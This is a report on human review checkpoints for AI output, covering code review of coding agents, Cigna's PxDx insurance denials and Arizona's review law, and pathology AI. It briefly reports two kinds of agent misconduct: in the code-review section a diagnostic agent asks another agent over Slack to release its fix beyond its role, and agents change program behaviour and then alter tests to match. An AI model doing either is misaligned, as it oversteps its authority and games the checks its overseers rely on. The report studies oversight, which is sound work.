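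There is even less evidence on how many defects reviewers find. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, reports that CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, found about 1.7 times as many problems in 320 AI-assisted pull requests as in 150 human-written ones. This comparison doesn't show how many of the problems people noticed. Raida and Hou studied 25,264 agent pull requests, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). The merge rate was 81.2% when one developer handled the change and 80.3% when several did. The extra developers may still have improved the code before it was merged, and the study didn't track later bugs.

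None of these studies planted faults, so none gives a detection rate. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the security team already tests Anthropic's AI reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them. The team could test Anthropic's engineers the same way.

### Should a senior engineer approve everything?

The main argument for senior approval is that a dangerous change can look normal in the diff. A senior engineer may know that a wiki page is out of date, or that another service depends on the column a developer wants to delete. The approval step can also stop an agent that exceeds its role. At Anthropic, an agent that was only supposed to diagnose faults asked a second agent over Slack to release its fix. According to Clinton, a human review gate caught the request.

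Agents produce a lot of code, and there are few senior engineers to approve it. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) describes a study of 718 firms by Fiona Chen and James Stratton. After adopting coding agents, the firms wrote about 30% more lines of code but did not complete significantly more tasks. A junior engineer told the researchers that on one project, only one senior engineer could approve changes and got to them about once a week.

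Slow approval may be only part of the explanation. Reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests hadn't grown, so the drafts may have become worse. Stricter approval rules after outages could also explain some of the increase. If poor drafts are the cause, requiring authors to fix them before requesting review would help more than adding reviewers, which wouldn't improve the drafts.

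Even with good drafts, a single approver causes delays well before running out of hours. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. Suppose that one engineer reviews full-time, 40 hours a week, and each review takes half an hour on average. With 40 changes a week, *u* is 0.5 and a change waits about 30 minutes. With 76 changes, *u* is 0.95 and the average wait is nine and a half working hours. The workload has not quite doubled, but the wait is 19 times as long.

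Sorting helps for the same reason. The web company Vercel used to require human approval for every change to its largest monorepo. It reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 after it let an agent approve and merge 58% of changes. In the example above, removing 58% of the 76 changes would leave 32 and cut the wait to 20 minutes. The changes left for people are probably harder, but even if each took an hour to review, the wait would be four hours. These figures don't show whether more faults get through.

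Anthropic's Claude Code team has published more about its results in Wang (2026), *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The team's stated aim is to minimise human review time without causing more incidents or reverts (changes it has to undo). One AI classifier sorts changes by risk, and another can send a change to a person even when its risk level doesn't require human review. The table is based on @IT's Japanese summary, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*.

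| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | None, if automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater | One |
| High | The most dangerous code and a few other fixed cases | Two |

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. That is a good result, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total would have risen by 20%. Better models may also explain some of the improvement, and the revert rate excludes faults that nobody noticed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the review tools.

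The Claude Code team is also moving away from requiring a second person. It wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. That could make sense for a reworded help page, but a change to how customers pay should still need approval from someone who didn't request it.

Anthropic has changed its position on human approval during the year. When it launched its AI reviewer in March, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". By November it was offering an agent that approves changes under a policy the customer's team writes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode. This is good advice because the team can compare the agent's decisions with its engineers' for a month and investigate the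 disagreements before letting the agent approve changes.

Someone still has to look for faults in the code an agent approves. Clinton says that Anthropic logs every automated approval and the reasons for it, and that people review a sample weighted toward riskier changes. Some of its codebases still require human approval for every change.

### Shrinking what a person has to check

Automated tests can catch some faults before the merge, and a careful release can limit the damage from others, so a team doesn't have to catch every fault in the diff. The reviewer can spend more time on the faults these measures handle badly.

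Tests run the new code and compare its behaviour with what the team expects, for example that a 10% discount on a $200 desk gives $180. They do this as thoroughly on the thousandth change as on the first. But an agent may write both the code and the test. Osmani warns that agents sometimes change how a program behaves and then alter the test to match, and therefore recommends reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code. A test can also pass by luck. One had passed on the platform but failed three of the five times an engineer at Bashi AI ran it. GitHub also lets a required test count as satisfied if its status is "skipped".

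In a staged release, the team gives the new version to a small group before releasing it more widely. Claude Code's developers usually put new behaviour behind a flag, a switch that turns it on or off without another deployment. Anthropic's employees try it first, then users on an early-release channel, then everyone else.

Suppose a company has a million customers and a fault affects 2% of those who receive the new version. A full release harms 20,000 people. If the company starts with 1% of customers and notices the problem before expanding the release, it harms 200. Releasing in stages works less well for rare faults. A fault that affects one customer in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of affecting nobody in a first group of 10,000, so the release would probably continue and the fault would reach about ten people.

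If something goes wrong, a rollback can restore the previous version in minutes, whereas finding and fixing the faulty line may take hours. But a rollback restores only the code, so it can't retrieve a leaked password or an email sent to customers, and it may not bring back deleted data.

Amazon's own explanation supports this approach. The company said its systems had allowed one engineer's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. A second engineer might have caught the bad advice or trusted the same wiki. A limit on how far the change could spread would have helped in either case.

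At its scale, Anthropic has to rely heavily on such measures. By September 2026, according to @IT, the company was merging more than 30,000 changes a day into its main codebase. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts. Anthropic has moved much of its automated testing to the period between merge and deployment. A company that does this should also ask for evidence during that period that the code is ready for customers, because approval at the merge no longer shows this.

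For most teams, a useful second review would start with actions a rollback can't undo: deleting or converting data, moving money, changing access permissions, and sending messages. It would also cover any change to the tests or to the gate itself. Osmani suggests refusing to review a pull request until it includes a statement of purpose and proof that someone has run the code. The reviewer can then ask whether the change does what the team wanted, which tests can't show if everyone has misunderstood the request.

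The reviewer should also try something that isn't in the diff. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they did this, for example by running the code on real data or on values at the edge of the permitted range. Reading the diff alone had added little.

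## Health insurance denials: laws that require a doctor to review each case

Many US states require one of an insurer's own doctors to review a refusal to pay for treatment on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. They do so because a refusal is harder to reverse than a faulty software change, which a team can often undo within minutes by restoring the previous version. A patient who is refused has to appeal, which can take months, and most patients never do.

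An insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment before or after the patient receives it. Some treatments need prior authorization, which means the insurer pays only if it has agreed in advance. After treatment, the patient's doctor sends the insurer a claim, a request for payment. At either stage, the insurer can refuse because it doesn't consider the treatment medically necessary, meaning that the patient's condition doesn't justify it under the insurer's coverage policy. Typically, a nurse screens the case and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides it.

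A denial can leave one patient with an unexpected bill and another without an operation. Arizona requires insurers to offer patients an expedited review for urgent cases, an ordinary appeal and a review by an independent outsider, according to the Arizona House of Representatives. But few people use these remedies, so they don't undo many mistakes, and the check before the denial matters most.

### PxDx: 300,000 denials in about 100 hours

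Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It lists tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify each one. Software compares the codes on a claim with this list and pays automatically if they match. If they don't, a medical director has to sign off on the denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening any patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told them. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. In total, that comes to

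300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

A full-time doctor works more than 300 hours in two months, so one doctor could have done all of these reviews in less than a third of that time. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours and required about 75 full-time doctors.

Cigna kept good records of who had signed what. The denial letter that ProPublica examined carried a medical director's signature, and a spreadsheet listed how many PxDx cases each director had handled. One had denied 121,000 claims in two months. According to these records, every review had been completed, but if the former employees are right, nobody had examined a single patient's file. Cigna's records also contained evidence of hasty review, because the company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that tracked how quickly they cleared their cases.

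One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so individual review doesn't guarantee a sensible decision either.

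### Cigna's account

Cigna disputes much of this. On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as "simple sorting technology" that involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning, and in a press release, Cigna (2023) calls it software and not "artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

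A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, though Cigna is right that it is very different from a language model. The label could determine whether a law that covers only AI applies, but it makes little difference to the checkpoint, since the doctor still has to decide whether to accept a computer's output.

Cigna's stronger defence is that PxDx does limited harm. The company says it applies PxDx to only about 50 low-cost services, after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims. If the other 6% were the 300,000 denials, the software handled about five million claims in those two months, most of them faster than a person could have. The treating doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and Cigna says doctors in its network shouldn't bill the patient for a PxDx denial.

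Cigna also says that its medical directors do review the claims. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports the company's statement that each unmatched claim goes to a physician for individual review, with at most 50 sent at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in the same lawsuit, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

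Even if this is accurate, the review adds little, because a doctor who compares the procedure and diagnosis codes with the policy is repeating the software's work. A doctor could also consider why this particular patient needed the test, but that reason is usually in the medical record, which Cigna doesn't mention. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

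### "Pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He wrote that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

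At this stage, a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to review anything. He dismissed all six patients' claims for benefits because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of them also lost their other claims because Cigna had no record of sending them the letter that accompanies a PxDx denial, and they offered no evidence that it had used the system on them.

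The rest of the case is still going. By August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027 and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Those documents may eventually show how long the doctors spent on each claim and what they saw. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the patients asked to represent a class of three million people. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

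### Arizona's rule

Since July 2026, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has required an insurer's medical director to "individually review" a denial for lack of medical necessity before the insurer issues it, a step the patients say Cigna failed to take. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation. The rule covers both claims and prior authorization.

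The law places the review well, just before a denial, and lets insurers approve as many requests as they like automatically. It makes sense to use doctors' time on denials because a wrongly denied test can harm a patient's health, which is worse than an insurer paying for a test it should have denied.

The law is less satisfactory in scope, because it doesn't define "individually review" or require the director to open the patient's record. The word "solely" could also allow a cursory review. A director who reads the software's recommendation, glances at the coverage policy and agrees has consulted two sources and could claim to have exercised judgment, even if the review took five seconds.

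Enforcement is even weaker because the text sets no penalty or minimum review time and doesn't require a log. The state's general insurance law may supply a penalty, but an inspector would still have to work out what counts as a violation. The Arizona Legislature had considered a version with a clearer consequence for the reviewer.

| | Earlier House version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Insurers may not use it to deny care on medical grounds | Not mentioned |
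| Reviewer | One of many kinds of licensed health professional | The medical director |
| What they review | Each claim or request | The denial |
| Grounds for denial covered | Medical necessity, experimental status and other medical judgments | Medical necessity |
| Independent judgment | Not mentioned | Required |
| If the reviewer skips the review | The reviewer commits unprofessional conduct | No stated penalty |

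Cigna could have replied to the ban by saying that PxDx isn't AI, even though the ban sounds stricter than the enacted wording. The enacted wording covers a recommendation from "any other source", which includes a language model, a list of codes or a colleague. This avoids the weakness of court certificates that apply only to AI-written text. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents the law as preventing AI from making the final decision, and the law should have that effect without mentioning AI. The bill's sponsor, Julie Willoughby, told Fox News that the bill ensures "a doctor, not a computer" makes medical decisions.

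Losing the penalty matters more. A doctor who could be disciplined for signing a denial without reading it has a strong reason to refuse a batch of 50. Lawyers are similarly answerable for the briefs they sign. But the doctor would take the blame for a workload the insurer set. A better rule would also fine the insurer for each denial that nobody reviewed, so that it had to provide enough reviewers.

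Arizona no longer requires medical directors to sign written denials of prior authorization. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that the requirement ended in September 2025, although insurers must still record which director was responsible. Patients lose little protection, because the signatures on PxDx denials proved little and an inspector can still find out whom to question.

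### California is more specific

California already had a rule that only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary. Judge Drozd relied on that rule when he let some of the patients sue under state law. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds requirements for insurers that use AI, an algorithm "or other software tool" in these decisions. That wording would make it hard for an insurer to avoid the law by calling its system sorting technology.

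SB 1120 also requires the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A reviewer who sees only a procedure code and a diagnosis code can't do that. The law doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, but an inspector can at least check whether the reviewer had access to these records. The state regulator can fine a health plan for each failure.

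State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company like Cigna only to process the claims, and states can't fix this by rewording the laws. Those workers are protected mainly by federal law and the terms of their own plan, so Drozd's reading of "medical director" could matter well beyond California.

### Requiring two people

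The European Union has gone further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, as the IAPP article explains. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a biometric match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

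It is important that the two people work separately. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If they work independently, both will confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second person simply goes along with the first person's yes, the rate is still 20%. In practice, the rate would fall somewhere in between, because people tend to make mistakes on the same faces. Having four partners helped little in the Chicago case because each relied on the others.

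The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This large exception covers areas in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. The Act originally required compliance from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements to December 2027 at the latest.

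Requiring two doctors to review every insurance denial would double the reviewing time, which would be hard to justify for a vitamin D test. A second review would be more reasonable before an insurer stops paying for a frail patient's rehabilitation, because a mistake could do lasting harm before the appeal is over.

### What a regulator could check

A regulator enforcing a rule like Arizona's could start by checking how long doctors spend on each case. In 1.2 seconds, a doctor can't read a diagnosis, let alone a medical record. A longer time is still little evidence of a good review, as the experiment with emissions figures showed.

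The regulator should ask for the time spent on every case, because an average can hide cases that got no review. If doctors spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred and no time on the other 99, the average would be 1.2 seconds. A legal minimum of, for example, two minutes would be a mistake, because doctors could leave a case open without reading it, and some simple cases take less time. The regulator would do better to use very short times to choose which denials to investigate.

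The insurer's software can also record which documents the reviewer opened. A reviewer who never opened a patient's file can't have considered the patient's history, though opening the file doesn't prove that the reviewer read it. Checking this log takes little effort and would quickly catch an insurer whose doctors sign denials in batches.

Next, the regulator could ask how often medical directors reject a proposed denial. A rate of zero across 60,000 cases would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove carelessness by itself, just as the 97% approval rate for coding agents' commands doesn't.

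Patients' success rate on appeal is easier to find and just as easy to misread. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* puts it at around 80% for Cigna but gives no source. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, gives 2023 figures for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. That year, these plans denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of the appeals.

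People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the 80% success rate doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong. Successful appeals amount to roughly 10% of all denials (0.12 × 0.8), and some of them probably succeeded because the doctor sent in new documents. Nobody knows how many of the 2.8 million denials that weren't appealed would have been upheld.

A regulator could estimate how often denials are wrong by having independent doctors decide a random sample again, including denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 cases would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points. At 20 minutes per case, the work would take about 133 hours, compared with the roughly 100 hours that Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on 300,000 claims.

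Since 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans and some other insurers to publish the share of prior authorization requests that they approve, deny and approve after an appeal, along with the average time from request to decision. Patients can use that average to estimate how long they may have to wait, but it doesn't show how long a doctor spends on each request, which can be two seconds after five days in a queue.

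Finally, the regulator should ask what targets the reviewers have to meet. UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to internal documents, the subsidiary that built it wanted stays in 2023 to be within 1% of the algorithm's estimates, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline. A reviewer under such pressure could read a patient's entire record and still not exercise independent judgment.

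### Cost and delay

Insurers object that real review is expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the traditional way can cost a few hundred dollars. Muney said reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. Cigna says the savings from PxDx go to its clients, mainly employers, which can use them to hold down premiums. Drozd acknowledged a similar trade-off, noting that under California's rule people can no longer choose a cheaper policy that lets a machine decide what is medically necessary.

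In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had cost $200 to review, Cigna would have lost more than $1 million a year. It added the test, which made financial sense only because the review cost almost nothing.

However, a proper review might cost less than $200. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time costs $12.50, although someone also has to obtain the patient's records. If reviewing a claim for a cheap test still costs too much, the insurer can pay it without review, as Cigna did for the nerve test before 2014. Some patients would then have tests they didn't need, and everyone's premiums would be slightly higher.

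For larger decisions, the workload looks manageable if doctors review only the denials. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023. At ten minutes each, reviewing all of them would have kept about 4,200 doctors busy for the year, while reviewing only the 3.2 million denials would have taken about 270.

Delay is more serious before treatment than after it. An insurer with too few reviewers could leave a request unanswered, and a patient who hasn't received a denial may have nothing to appeal. HB 2175 sets no deadline, so it works only alongside rules that do. Federal rules, for example, give Medicare Advantage plans seven days to answer an ordinary request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one.

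For claims like van Terheyden's, the insurer could avoid many denials without using a medical director's time. Cigna already lets the treating doctor correct a diagnosis code after a denial. It could ask for the correction first, give the doctor two weeks to reply, and send a medical director only the claims that still don't match, along with the doctor's explanation. The practice would wait longer to be paid, but fewer patients would be denied coverage because of a wrong code, and the medical director would have more than the code to review.

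## Pathology: recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

Cigna's medical directors started from a denial that software had already proposed. Most of the other reviewers described so far were also given a finished draft, command or code change to accept or reject. A checkpoint can instead require the reviewer to examine the case and record a finding before seeing the AI's answer.

A doctor who agrees with an AI's "suspicious" mark may have recognised the cancer or may have trusted the mark. Writing down "cancer" before seeing the mark removes that doubt. Judging first should also reduce anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first information received. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first only has to find it plausible, without working out an answer from the evidence.

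### Paige Prostate

To test for prostate cancer, a doctor takes thin cores of tissue with a needle, often 12 to 14 per patient. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, then looks for cancer in slices of each core, where a tumour may be less than half a millimetre across. In September 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Paige Prostate to help pathologists with this search, describing it as the first AI software designed to find the area of a prostate biopsy image most likely to contain cancer.

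The agency's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *Paige Prostate*, gives the order of steps:

1. A scanner makes a digital image of the slide, and the software immediately analyses it in the background.
2. The pathologist reviews the whole image and decides on "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", which means that they need more information.
3. The pathologist activates Paige Prostate to see its output. If the software classes the slide as suspicious, it marks the single most suspicious spot.
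4. A pathologist who has already found cancer has nothing more to do. One who chose "no cancer" or "defer" gets a prompt to look again, starting at the marked spot.
5. The pathologist keeps or changes the diagnosis, which should not rest on the software's output alone.

The second step requires a decision, but no step requires the pathologist to enter it before activating the software. The summary mentions modifying the "original diagnosis", so some laboratories may record one, but it describes no lock that hides the output until the pathologist has done so. Because the software has already analysed the slide, a pathologist in a hurry could presumably activate it as soon as the image opens. In routine use, judging first is therefore closer to an optional sign-off than to a hard gate.

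In the study that supported the authorization, pathologists recorded their first finding for every slide in an electronic form. The evidence for Paige Prostate therefore comes from a stricter procedure than the one its users have to follow. A laboratory could get the same record with almost no extra work. Pathologists already have to activate the software, so the laboratory could replace the activation control with three buttons labelled "cancer", "no cancer" and "defer". One click would then record the finding and reveal the output.

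### What the pathologists changed

Sixteen pathologists each examined 527 slide images, 171 with cancer and 356 without. They read each slide first without the software and then immediately again with its output. The table shows the average per pathologist. A "defer" counts as correct on a slide with cancer and as a false alarm on a benign one, as in the study.

| | Slides with cancer (171) | Benign slides (356) |
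|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 153.0 (89.5%) | 314.9 (88.4%) |
| Changed from wrong to correct | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| Changed from correct to wrong | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct at the end | 165.6 (96.8%) | 318.6 (89.5%) |

On average, pathologists missed 18 cancers before seeing the AI's results and corrected about three quarters of those misses afterwards. They rarely gave up a correct finding of cancer. Judging first should have this effect, because a pathologist who has already seen a tumour has good reason to ignore software that detects none. The small improvement on benign slides could be due to chance.

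However, in about 10.6 of the 13.3 corrections, the pathologist changed "no cancer" to "defer" rather than "cancer". The share of cancers that pathologists called cancer outright rose less, from 75.6% to 80.2%. A deferral is still valuable because it leads to more stains or a colleague's opinion. But pathologists in a real laboratory can get either whenever they have doubts, which the study didn't allow.

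The task was also harder than usual because about half of the cancer slides were chosen for their tiny tumours. The gain of 7.3 percentage points was measured per slide, and FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower", since a patient with cancer often has it in several cores and missing one may not change the diagnosis. The gain varied between pathologists, from 0.6 points for one of the two prostate specialists to 24 for one of the generalists.

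The study also does not show that judging first is better than seeing the AI's answer immediately, because nobody in it saw the AI's answer first. Every reading with the software was also a second look at the same slide, and a second look alone might have caught some of the missed cancers.

### How FDA authorizes later devices

Paige Prostate went through De Novo review, a route for new types of device with low to moderate risk. The review created a category that later products can enter through a simpler route, 510(k), by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Makers of products in this category must state that the software only supplements a pathologist's full evaluation of the slide, and they must test pathologists with and without it. The rules don't require the pathologist to judge the slide before seeing the software's result.

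As of May 2026, *FDA Product Code QPN* listed only two devices in the category. FDA (2025) cleared the second, Galen Second Read, through the 510(k) route, and its maker, Ibex, now calls it Ibex Prostate Detect. Galen Second Read enforces the order better than Paige Prostate does. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, the laboratory uploads a patient's slides only after a pathologist has diagnosed the case as benign, so there is no AI answer to see before that diagnosis.

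Twelve pathologists in one study initially missed cancer or suspicious tissue in 113 readings and corrected 41 of them (36%) with help from the AI, Galen. They also changed 36 correct benign readings into false alarms. One pathologist corrected eight of nine misses, while two others corrected none of their eleven.

Pathologists probably rejected many correct warnings. In a separate study of cases that pathologists had originally called benign, the software flagged 81% of the slides on which they had missed something. At that rate, it would have flagged about 92 of the 113 misses here, and the pathologists would have dismissed more than half of those flags. False alarms may partly explain this. In the separate study, the software flagged at least one slide for 53% of patients with nothing suspicious, so a pathologist using it would soon get used to dismissing warnings.

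Other pathology products are used at different points in the review. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026) describes ArteraAI Prostate, which FDA authorized in 2025 to estimate the risk that a cancer will spread or kill the patient within ten years. Laboratories use it only after a pathologist has diagnosed cancer. Genius Cervical AI, authorized in 2024, is used before the diagnosis. It chooses cells from a cervical smear and shows them to the reviewer. FDA requires a person to make the diagnosis in both cases, but it accepts AI help either before or after the person's first look.

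### Experiments that change the order

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements and asked whether each defendant's probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. To test the effect of order, half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's answer, and half judged it afterward.

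In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong answer. But when the judge-first group then saw the AI's answer and could confirm or modify it, their accuracy fell to 43%. The other group scored 34% at the equivalent step, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

At least 17 of the 74 people who judged first therefore gave up a correct answer. Only 10 of the 74 agreed with the AI at the end, so most of those who finished with a wrong answer must have settled on "medium". The wrong advice more often made them doubt their own answer than accept the AI's. Innolitics writes that Paige Prostate's order prevents anchoring. That may be true of the first reading, but this experiment suggests that a wrong answer from the AI can still mislead people afterward.

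Earlier results were more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals. People who judged first did better when the AI was wrong and followed it less often, though they still followed it sometimes. In Green and Chen's experiment on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, people were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate.

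More recent work also suggests that seeing the AI's answer first can make people less accurate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an April 2026 experiment in which participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the patterns the AI got wrong, people who had its help made errors about a third of the time, even if they had been warned about AI errors. People working alone made errors on 4% of the same patterns. This comparison, which the experiments on patient messages and emissions figures lacked, shows that most people could have answered correctly without the AI.

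### When following the AI is the better bet

The strongest objection to judging first is that people also become less willing to accept good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the X-ray, and the other eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

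Those who judged first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 findings, which is about 5% of the findings on which they initially disagreed with the AI. The next table covers the findings on which experts usually agree, where it is clearer who was right.

| | AI shown at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

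Judging first cost two percentage points when the AI was right and gained four when it was wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share *q* of cases, judging first improves accuracy only if

4 × q > 2 × (1 − q), or q > 1/3

The AI in this study was wrong on about 6% of all findings. At that rate, judging first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. The study had so few radiologists that the exact error rate below which judging first lowers accuracy is very uncertain. But as AI systems improve, sticking to a first judgment lowers accuracy more.

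A hospital might care about more than accuracy, though, and accept more false alarms if its doctors missed fewer tumours. The order also made little difference when the AI flagged a finding that needed urgent care. In those cases, 67% of the radiologists' diagnoses agreed with the AI if they saw its answer at once and 65% if they judged first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the dangerous findings.

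The radiologists who judged first also found the AI less useful, which isn't surprising since they rarely took its advice. A hospital that asks radiologists to judge first will probably get some complaints.

How much time this adds depends on the work. Those who judged first averaged 189 seconds per X-ray and the others 191, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Fogliato and colleagues cite other designs that slow people down before they can use AI advice, and those did take longer. A pathologist has to read the slide anyway, so recording a finding adds only a click. At the furniture company, a manager who works out the price before opening the AI's quotation repeats much of the salesperson's work. It would make more sense to do this for a few large orders than for every quotation.

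Judging first also helps little when reviewers can't form a sensible view alone. A pathologist can't reliably estimate a patient's ten-year risk by eye, so a first guess would add little to ArteraAI's estimate. The people who checked emissions figures had trouble applying the counting rules, so asking them to work out the figures first would probably have produced more wrong ones.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

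In all these designs, the same person decides whether to stick with their first answer, and people aren't very good at this. Some of Agudo's participants gave up correct answers, while Fogliato's radiologists kept most of their first answers, right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, these radiologists were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than those who had seen its answer from the start.

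In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) have a person and an AI system judge each case independently, so the first reviewer doesn't decide whether to follow the AI. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In every dataset that Berger and colleagues examined, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide whether to follow it. Their explanation is that people can't tell good advice from bad well enough to benefit from the choice.

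Suppose that each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In a yes-or-no decision, the first person and the AI are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%. They disagree in the other 26%, and the second person settles 80% of those correctly. The overall accuracy is

0.72 + 0.26 × 0.80 = 92.8%

This beats either the person or the AI alone, and only about a quarter of cases need a second person. The gain would be smaller in practice if the same cases are difficult for both people and AI systems. Nobody rechecks a case that both get wrong, so a hospital should still check a sample of the cases on which they agree.

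Like the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches, this works only if the first two judgments really are independent.

### What a record of the first judgment can prove

An ordinary review log shows only the final decision. If the Paige study had recorded only that, FDA would have known that pathologists got 165.6 of the 171 cancer slides right after seeing the AI's judgment, but not that they had got 153 right before seeing it. Researchers also compare first and final judgments to measure reliance on AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's advice and then made a final prediction. The difference between the two predictions showed how much the advice had influenced them.

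A laboratory could do this continuously. It would store the first finding, the AI's answer and the final finding, and have independent experts establish the correct answer for a random sample of slides. The benefit of the AI is then

net corrections = changes from wrong to correct − changes from correct to wrong

The same sample shows how well pathologists resist the AI's mistakes. Of the slides the AI got wrong, the laboratory can count how many the pathologist got right at first and how many of those they still had right at the end. This gives a detection rate for real errors without planting any, but errors may be so rare that collecting enough of them takes months.

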